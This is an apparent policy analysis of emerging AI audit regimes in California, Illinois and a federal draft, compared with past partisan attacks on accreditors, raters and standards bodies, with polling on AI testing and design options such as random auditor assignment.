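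The final law is also vaguer about what IVOs should look for. The 2025 bill listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, "malign persuasion" and models that act on their own or escape. The commission would have looked at safety, reliability and security, among other things. The final text refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model". This avoids a fight over persuasion, since critics could easily have compared testing for it to fact-checking political speech. But it lets the agency decide whether an IVO must be able to test for racial bias, political slant or neither.

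The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what an auditor can realistically test. But they will also help choose the criteria for their employers' auditors, and critics see the same problem in Europe's standards committee.

### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law about its AI.

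Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal could hurt an auditor more than losing its IVO status, because auditors will have to be registered to sell covered audits but won't have to be IVOs.

Legislators weakened one of the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters, the final law only forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity. The earlier rule might have excluded too many of the few people who understand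 these systems, but the final one lets an auditor start negotiating a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state accountancy board, which investigates and reports back. A second body would therefore examine an accounting firm's case but not a small nonprofit evaluator's.

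### Illinois requires an audit

California had considered mandatory audits several times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots whose earlier versions would have required audits. Each bill lost the requirement or failed. New York legislators also took an audit requirement out of the state's frontier AI law, after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

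Illinois kept its requirement, and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Auditing AI for catastrophic risks was evidently not yet a partisan issue in Illinois, even while federal officials were attacking some of the people who do it.

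The law's audit rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed that framework and the law's other requirements. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property.

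The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns the stake in Goodfire that it bought in 2025, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether Accenture's billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic would count.

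Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, and the copy it sends to the state may be redacted too. By contrast, a policy proposal Anthropic published in June 2026 would have evaluators publish their own reviews and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

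No state official approves auditors in advance, but they must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards hardly exist yet for AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of candidates, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

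Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An audit that publicly reports a violation may worry developers more than the penalty would.

### Compliance and adequacy

Illinois auditors check whether a developer keeps its promises, and the developer decides what to promise. Suppose two developers test their models on the same set of dangerous biology tasks. Developer A promises in its framework not to release a model that completes more than 50% of them, and Developer B sets its limit at 90%. Both models complete 70%, and both developers release them without further precautions. The auditor must report a deviation by A but not by B, although the two models are equally dangerous on this test.

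This penalizes the more cautious developer and may encourage others to promise less. But it helps when the subject is politically disputed, because neither the auditor nor a state official has to decide how much risk is too much, and an auditor who reports that A broke its own rule can prove it.

The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, would go further by having auditors assess whether large developers' safety measures are adequate, as well as check their compliance. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these developers would have to hire an IVO to do this, and that the director of CAISSI, the federal AI testing center, would license and oversee IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the proposal on June 4, 2026, as a draft for comment before formal introduction, according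 to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more members of each party joined them.

In the example, a federal IVO could therefore object to Developer B's limit of 90%. That would close the loophole but require the IVO to make a value judgment that people could attack as political. Congress could reduce this problem by setting the limits itself. The draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, but a general definition is unlikely to settle a choice between 50% and 90%.

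### Federal licenses and state laws

The draft is stricter than either state law in several other ways. Developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The center would receive the results, publish summaries of the combined findings, and refer possible violations to the US attorney general. It would also set the IVOs' qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

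The AI center's director would have more power over auditors than the Secretary of Education has over college accreditors, because the director would decide both who may audit and how they must do it.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If the three years began in January 2027 and Illinois's audit requirement counted as such a law, developers would avoid the first two years of Illinois audits. They would undergo federal audits instead, which might be better. But if a federal official revoked an auditor's license for political reasons, the auditor could no longer rely on state-required audits for work.

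Supporters of preemption can fairly say that a developer shouldn't need a separate audit of the same model for every state. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Illinois legislators had already tried to limit duplication by letting a state agency accept equivalent federal rules. Latham & Watkins thinks a federal framework with its own audits could eventually qualify, although the act's provision on equivalent rules begins with safety incident reporting.

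### The White House accord

The fastest of these schemes is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

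These deadlines are in an odd order, because an auditor normally needs to know the standard before checking whether a company meets it. Auditors hired in December will have to wait for the January standards or begin with criteria that each company chooses. Starting early may still be useful, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

A deadline for hiring an auditor leaves open who qualifies as one, what the auditor examines and who sees the result. Illinois's statute takes more than two pages to address those questions. Anthropic already has METR's evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. If those arrangements count as hiring an auditor, the two companies may have little left to do. But METR usually does evaluations rather than audits. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, so an audit designed for OpenAI would also miss much of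 Nvidia's business.

Audit firms stand to gain from the accord, and would gain more from detailed or compulsory requirements. That is a reason to treat their criticisms of a voluntary scheme with caution, as with Fathom's case for SB 813, but it doesn't make the criticisms wrong. A company that has only promised to hire an auditor can choose a friendly one, limit what the auditor examines and keep an embarrassing report private, unless the terms of the promise prevent this.

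### Who could remove an auditor after an election

The schemes put different people in charge of the auditors:

| Scheme | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who could remove an auditor? | Who could change the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The secretary of the Government Operations Agency, whom the governor appoints | The same agency |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No official directly, but the elected attorney general could sue the developer | The developer for its own framework, and the legislature for the law |
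| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, twice a year | The director of CAISSI | The director, within limits set by Congress |
| White House accord | Only by voluntary promise | No official formally, but the White House could press the company | The White House and the companies, by agreement |

Newsom signed SB 813, but California will have a new governor in January 2027, a year before the IVO criteria are due, and the new governor's appointee will probably write most of the rules. An IVO can be suspended for conduct that calls its objectivity or competence into question, which is the ground for suspension most open to abuse. One secretary might apply it to an auditor that refuses to test for racial bias, and another to an auditor whose staff are effective altruists. The law gives an IVO no fixed term and no right to a hearing, though the agency could add both to its procedures. An IVO that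 lost its designation for political reasons would still keep most of its potential clients, because no company needs an IVO.

The federal draft would give a single official the most power. Large developers could hire only licensed IVOs, so an auditor that lost its license would lose those clients at once. The center's leaders have changed often, even without an election. A president who took office in January 2029 and wanted different auditors might only need a new director.

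Illinois's attorney general has much less control. To challenge a developer's choice of auditor, the attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge that the auditor lacked competence or had a forbidden financial interest. That makes it hard to punish an auditor for its politics. The developer can also replace an auditor whose report it disliked, because the law requires an audit every year but doesn't require the developer to keep the same auditor.

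Auditors under the accord hold no license that the White House could revoke, but its officials can still make their preferences known. The Pentagon has already attacked effective altruism in public, and four of the six companies sell AI models to the government or want to. An IVO that lost a federal license could ask a court to examine the reasons, but an auditor that a company passed over to avoid trouble with the White House might never learn why.

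## What the cases share and where they differ

Most laws and agreements on AI auditing are too new for anyone to have attacked the auditors who will work under them, so the older disputes are the best available guide to what might happen. In the table, "authority left" means how much a body's verdicts still affect what other people do.

| Body or check | Source of authority | What critics disputed | Main critics | Instrument | Response | Authority left |
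|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College accreditors | Federal recognition | Diversity standards, neglect of student outcomes | Republican officials | New conditions for recognition | Dropped diversity standards, began adopting the new criteria | Large, but the government sets more of the criteria |
| ACICS | Federal recognition | Lax oversight of bad colleges | Obama and Biden administrations | Withdrawal of recognition | Sued and appealed | None |
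| ESG raters | Investor demand | Climate and social factors | Republican officials, some environmentalists | Investigations, a state boycott law | Withdrew a few products | Most |
| Proxy advisers | Investor demand | Climate and diversity policies | Executives, Republican officials | Disclosure laws, fraud suits, subpoenas | Won early cases, but softened their policies | Most, though some clients have left |
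| Meta's American fact-checkers | Contracts with Meta | Alleged liberal bias | Republican politicians, then Meta | End of the program | Denied censoring anyone | None on Meta's American platforms |
| NewsGuard | Advertiser demand | Ratings of conservative sites | Newsmax, federal officials | FTC investigation, orders binding ad agencies | Sued, and cut back its reports | Little among the largest agencies |
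| FASB | SEC recognition | Stock options, fair value, tax disclosure | Companies, banks, both parties | Votes and threats in Congress | Gave way in 1994 and 2009, held firm in 2004 and 2025 | Nearly all |
| PCAOB | Federal statute | Strict rules and inspections | Accounting firms, House Republicans | New members, a smaller budget | Proposed looser rules | Full legal powers, under a new board |
| New York City's bias audits | City law | Weak enforcement | State comptroller | A critical review | City promised improvements | Little, since few employers publish audits |
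| Colorado's AI assessments | State law | Duty to prevent unequal results | xAI, Justice Department, industry | Lawsuit and lobbying | Legislators replaced the law | None |
| CAISSI | Administration's support, agreements with developers | Who controls it | White House officials | Staff changes, a halt in publication | Kept testing, published less | Some, with doubtful independence |
| METR and similar evaluators | Reputation, access from developers | Ties to Anthropic and donors | Conservative writers, some safety advocates | Public criticism | Disclosed many ties | Growing |
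| European AI standards committee | Recognition in EU law | Number of company members | Corporate Europe Observatory | Published research | Kept drafting, with fewer steps | Intact, but its standards are late |

### Three ways to lose authority

Bodies that depend on legal recognition mostly lost control of their criteria. Colleges still need accreditors for federal aid, but accreditors must now apply some criteria that the Education Department chose. The White House ordered similar changes to NIST's risk framework. FASB also gave up some control in 1994, when it weakened its own rule because it expected the government to do so otherwise. This loss is easy to overlook because the body keeps its name, staff and legal powers.

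Bodies that depend on demand for their services lost customers. Meta stopped paying its American fact-checkers, and the big advertising agencies agreed to stop routinely using ratings like NewsGuard's. Courts can do little once customers have left. Customers can also leave quickly, as Meta did with one announcement, while the Education Department spent months on its accreditation rule.

Legal costs and threats also damage a reputation for accuracy, though less directly. A rater maintains one by publishing judgments, including unwelcome ones, and an investigation makes every judgment more expensive. NewsGuard gave up its reports on domestic misinformation in advertising, and S&P dropped its ESG scores from credit reports while several states were investigating it. Neither change required proof that the company's judgments were wrong. The halt in CAISI's reports could damage its reputation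 without a lawsuit, since a testing center that publishes little gives outsiders little reason to trust it.

### Testing five explanations

Value-laden criteria explain fairly well which bodies a party attacked. Accreditors, ESG raters, proxy advisers, fact-checkers and Colorado's law all fit, and NewsGuard partly does. But they explain much less about which bodies were weakened. ESG raters still have most of their business. The PCAOB, whose work is highly technical, lost its leaders, and officials restricted CAISI although few people objected to what it measured. New York City's bias audits rest on the same disputed idea as Colorado's assessments, yet neither party has campaigned against them, perhaps because the city requires so little of employers.

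Dependence on one government decision explains how fast a body can fall. This explanation fits accreditors, ACICS, the PCAOB, CAISSI and Colorado's law, as well as Meta's fact-checkers if one company's decision counts too. NewsGuard had many customers, but six agencies handled so much advertising that a few FTC orders could reach them all. FASB is harder to fit, because the SEC could withdraw FASB's recognition but has no replacement ready. The European committee has similar protection, since EU negotiators postponed the AI Act's rules partly to wait for its standards.

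Unreliable measurement is the weakest of the five. Only ACICS clearly lost its authority because it did its job badly. ESG raters often disagree about the same company, yet they have kept most of their clients. METR's estimates for a single model varied enormously, and its role has grown since. Errors still matter, because a mistake like PolitiFact's on the origin of COVID-19 gives critics an example they can use for years.

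A body is also vulnerable if nobody needs its verdict. This best explains why FASB held firm after Enron, when investors' complaints were hard to ignore. It also fits bias audits, since few rejected applicants know enough to ask for them. But people must need that particular body's verdict. Colleges badly need accreditation, but any recognized accreditor will do, so few fought for the old standards. CAISI doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI and members of both parties wanted it strengthened and officials reportedly halted its reports anyway. Investors likewise could not stop the SEC from replacing the PCAOB's members.

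The effect of a visible tie to one party is hard to test, because an attack can create the tie. NewsGuard became a symbol of liberal censorship even though a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* co-founded it. The first Trump administration supported ACICS, but ACICS still lost. Democrats wrote Colorado's law and then helped replace it. The evaluators' alleged tie is to effective altruism, whose members are mostly on the left, but it has done METR little harm so far.

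The two factors explain the cases better together than alone. Criteria that involve values attract a political party's attention, and dependence on one official or customer lets the party's attack succeed quickly. The best protection seems to be a group with money or votes that needs the body's own verdict and can't easily get it elsewhere. AI auditors don't yet have such a group, although insurers might become one.

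### What the comparison leaves out

Most of these cases are in the table because somebody attacked the organization involved, so they can't show how often value-laden criteria provoke an attack. A laboratory that tests kitchen appliances also makes a value judgment when it decides how much fire risk is acceptable, and no party campaigns against it. Estimating that rate would require a sample of auditors and standards bodies chosen without regard to whether they were attacked.

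The cases are also not independent. Accreditors, NewsGuard, Colorado's law and CAISI all came into conflict with the same administration within two years, so the pattern may reflect that administration's methods more than any general weakness of private checkers. Several of the disputes are still in court.

### What voters think of AI testing

AI auditors start with an advantage because voters in both parties want someone to test AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found identical support among Democrats and Republicans for mandatory tests before release. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), about nine in ten people in each party support independent review of the most powerful models. The parties disagree more about how the government has handled AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*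 (2026) and a September poll, *Trump and AI* (2026).

| Poll | Sample and date | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | Support mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Support government national-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Support requiring independent third-party review of the most powerful models | 91% | 87% |
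| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, September 15–16, 2026 | Prioritize safety over innovation | 80% | 73% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June 16–July 19, 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, September 15–16, 2026 | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% |

Wording affects these numbers a lot. Verasight's results for independent review add up to 100% with no unsure responses, so people with no opinion probably had to pick a side. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, about one in six people were unsure about mandatory testing. The Star-Telegram reports a wider party gap from that poll, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supporting a "formal review process", but those figures seem to come from a question that compared AI review to the approval of new drugs. The parties were only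 two points apart on a more plainly worded question.

Advocacy groups paid for some of the polling. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed Republican voters in May 2026. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) also asked 750 Republican voters about a case in which "national security experts determined" that a new AI system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, and 81% would let the government delay its release. But the question assumes the experts are right, which is what people would argue about in a real dispute.

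### Whether people would believe the testers

Public support for testing AI systems depends on who does it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports an earlier Gallup survey in which 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Distrust of the industry helps auditors. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults from late September in which 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. An auditor that seemed to work for those companies would probably face some of the same distrust.

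An October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarized issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Evaluators present themselves as scientists, so trust in them may also differ by party.

During a public dispute between the government and Anthropic, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic. But 56% of all adults said they didn't know enough to answer (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Many people would be hearing about AI auditors for the first time, possibly from a politician attacking the auditors.

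### Whether party cues would change their minds

A party cue is information about which party or politician supports a policy. Verasight tested one on a different AI proposal, which would require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. It told a randomly chosen part of its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Among Republicans, support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it. If about a third of the sample was Republican, a drop of 11 points is only slightly larger than chance could explain, so the experiment needs repeating.

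Experiments on other technical subjects have found similar effects. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement, and support fell among people who learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. An audit requirement might well lose support in the same way.

But some evidence suggests that most voters will accept safety testing from a president they dislike. The Institute for Family Studies found that 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported testing even as a proposal from the Trump White House, and only 5% opposed it. It did not compare people who heard Trump's name with people who didn't, so his name may still have reduced support.

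Opinion on AI can also change quickly. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favorably, according to The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris company rankings. By 2026, Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had fallen sharply. Support for testing has so far been steadier, perhaps because neither party's leaders have told their voters to oppose it.

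### What the November elections change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, puts their expected House total at 259. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If everyone votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

That makes a federal audit law more likely, though hardly certain. Hashim (2026) predicts in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress will pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim also thinks President Trump might sign it, which is more speculative. A statute could give CAISSI permanent duties and make its work harder to interrupt. It could also create the federal licenses that a later administration might use to punish auditors.

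Until January 2029 the executive branch keeps most of the instruments in the table, including recognition of accreditors, FTC orders and the choice of CAISSI's director. Democrats gain the power to investigate how the executive branch uses them. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas and set the agenda for hearings (Bracy 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). They could ask officials under oath whether anyone softened a CAISSI finding. They could also pressure evaluators they consider too friendly to the industry, and similar pressure worked quickly on FASB in 2009.

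AI may also be becoming a Democratic issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on it. If they campaign on AI safety in 2028, Republicans will have more reason to oppose the people who check it. But many Republican candidates ran against the expansion of AI in 2026, so their party has no settled position on it.

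### Catastrophic risk and fairness

For now, criteria about catastrophic risk are probably safer from party conflict than criteria about fairness. Illinois and Colorado both have Democratic governors, but the Illinois House approved audits for catastrophic risk with no votes against, while Colorado replaced its anti-discrimination law before the law took effect. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds.

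Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff offer an explanation in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted responded, so the case studies are the stronger evidence. Bills kept support from both parties when their sponsors relied on nonpartisan experts and avoided subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. Fairness audits raise one such subject, race and discrimination, whereas tests for biological weapons fall under national security, where Republicans are more comfortable, as the poll on national-security testing suggests.

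Jacobson and colleagues also found that agreement weakened as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Agreement on catastrophic-risk audits could weaken in the same way. Publishing a safety framework costs a developer little, but a failed audit that keeps a model off the market could cost billions of dollars and give the developer a strong reason to look for political allies. Climate change shows how such agreement can break down. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, campaigned on a cap on carbon emissions, and a few years later few Republican candidates would have dared to. The danger was still a scientific matter, but the remedies threatened particular industries and the two parties took opposite sides.

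International criteria may draw partisan opposition sooner. Fox News (2026) found in May that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. An auditor applying a European or international standard could therefore face opposition even if the standard covered only biological weapons.

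The two kinds of criteria may also end up in the same law. Bracy reports that Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's original act, won a seat in Congress in November. Bracy also quotes a lawyer who expects new momentum for rules on both safety and automated decisions. If one federal bill required the same licensed auditors to test for biological weapons and for unequal hiring rates, Republicans who supported the weapons tests would have a reason to oppose the auditors.

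## Designing AI assurance to withstand partisan attack

The older disputes suggest that AI auditors will be most vulnerable when their criteria involve values and when one official or customer can end their influence. Several designs could reduce these weaknesses, but each would stop only some attacks, and some would also make it harder to remove a bad auditor.

### Letting legislatures set the thresholds

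Auditors could report measurements and leave elected legislators to decide what counts as failure. Suppose a statute requires extra safeguards if a model raises the share of beginners who can finish a difficult biology exercise by more than 10 percentage points. An auditor who reports an increase of 12 points is making a factual claim that another laboratory can check. Anyone who thinks the limit should be 20 points can ask the legislature to change it.

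*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on using private standards, already makes a similar distinction. Under the circular, mainly empirical methods of measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors.

The main drawback of setting safety thresholds in statute is delay. Legislatures are slow, and a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year because every new model fails it. A statute can avoid some of this by specifying the harm, such as the extra help a model gives a beginner, instead of a score on a named test. But someone then has to use judgment to design a test that measures the harm.

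This option would not stop people who object to the threshold from attacking the measurement instead. A developer that would lose billions of dollars under a limit of 10 points has good reason to find fault with any test that yields 12. Legislators also have to choose what auditors measure, and they may never agree on whether to include fairness.

### Balanced boards and open procedure

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit that accredits American standards developers, has rules for writing standards such as test methods. Anyone directly affected may take part, and membership in an organization can't be a condition for voting. The developer must announce the project, invite public comments, answer objections in writing and hear appeals. For safety standards, ANSI's usual test of balance is that no single interest, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third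 of the votes. Europe's AI standards committee would fail that test if the 55% of its members who worked for companies or consultancies counted as one interest.

ANSI's categories are economic, however. A committee with the right mix of producers, users and independent experts could still consist entirely of Democrats.

Circular A-119 gives this kind of procedure some legal weight. Federal agencies must use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of writing their own, unless that would be illegal or impractical. To qualify, a standards body needs openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. An agency that writes its own standard must report its reasons to the budget office. An auditor that used a consensus standard could therefore make an agency explain why it wanted a different one.

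This protection is weaker than it looks. An agency can call a private standard impractical if it thinks the standard would be less effective than its own. Congress wrote the basic preference into law in 1995, but the budget office could change the circular's details by itself. In April 2025, it rescinded and reinstated a different circular by memorandum, according to the White House's list of memoranda.

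*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition of balance, and sometimes dramatic differences in how standards bodies apply the idea. The definition can matter in court, because Congress gives antitrust protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures. NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, sued an association that wrote standards for such tests, complaining that the association was dominated by the companies whose products NSS tested. The Justice Department intervened in 2019, arguing that the association might not qualify for the protection.

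Open procedure is also slow and expensive. It would not have stopped the White House from ordering changes to NIST's risk framework, because the government owns the framework and can edit it.

### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

A board can also be balanced by party. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Important decisions need four votes, so neither party can punish the other's candidates on its own. This protection matters because a commission controlled by one party could seriously harm its opponents, but the same rule lets either party's members block enforcement by voting together.

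The commission now lacks a quorum, which is a worse problem than tied votes. President Trump removed a Democratic commissioner in February 2025, and several Republicans resigned. The FEC was down to two members before the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, reports that the commission has been unable to meet about possible violations for 19 months, its longest period without a quorum in half a century. Dozens of complaints will probably be dismissed. The president, who nominates new commissioners, is the subject of at least one pending case.

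An AI standards board could avoid tied votes by having an odd number of members, and could reduce the risk of vacancies by having several people or organizations appoint them. When the FEC lacks a quorum, enforcement largely stops, so anyone who dislikes enforcement benefits from leaving seats empty. If an AI board's existing tests and auditors' licenses instead stayed in force until the board changed them, its opponents would gain less by paralyzing it. The tests might become outdated, but that would give both parties a reason to fill the seats.

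### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to get a private environmental audit every year. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state pollution control board. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

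But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, with 240 remaining in the old system and 233 chosen at random for a new one. The new system had four parts:

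- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

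Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. Readings in that range made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously low.

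The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. The main problem was therefore how plants hired and paid auditors, not unusually dishonest firms.

The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is a research network that Duflo co-founded.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to expect that it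 would act on an honest audit. The board seldom threatened to close a plant or ordered its electricity cut off for a reading less than 50% over the limit, but usually did one or the other for a reading more than ten times the limit.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

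### How fear of losing a client changes a report

Suppose an auditor finds that a model raises beginners' success by 12 points, above the legal limit of 10. The auditor could lower the figure to 9 without lying outright, perhaps by excluding volunteers who seemed unusually skilled. The developer is worth $5 million in future profit to the auditor, whose whole business, including this client, is worth $20 million. If it reports 12, there is a 60% chance that the developer will hire someone else, for an expected loss of $3 million. If it reports 9, there is a 5% chance that someone will discover what it did and ruin it, for an expected loss of $1 million.

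| Arrangement | Expected loss from reporting 12 | Expected loss from reporting 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor | $3 million | $1 million |
| Same, but rechecks raise the chance of discovery to 20% | $3 million | $4 million |
| Random assignment and the same rechecks | $0 | $4 million |
| Same, but an official might revoke the auditor's license for reporting 12 | $6 million | $4 million |

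Under the first arrangement, an auditor that cares only about money softens the report. Rechecks make honesty slightly cheaper than softening, and random assignment makes it much cheaper because the developer can no longer fire the auditor. In the last row, the government wants the model released, and there is a 30% chance that it will respond to an unwelcome result by revoking the auditor's license, which would end its whole $20 million business. Softening the report then pays again, because the government that runs the random assignment can still punish the auditor.

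### Random assignment for AI auditors

A fee on developers, like the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed on public companies, could pay for a similar system. There would be far fewer auditors than in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year. With half a dozen large AI developers and a few competent auditors, excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only one or two names in a lottery. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases, and three years might be reasonable for AI.

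Rechecks would be expensive too. An engineering college can recheck a factory audit by visiting with the same instruments the auditor used, but rechecking an AI audit requires access to a confidential model and perhaps hundreds of new volunteers. Repeating one important test in each audit may be more practical than repeating a fifth of all tests.

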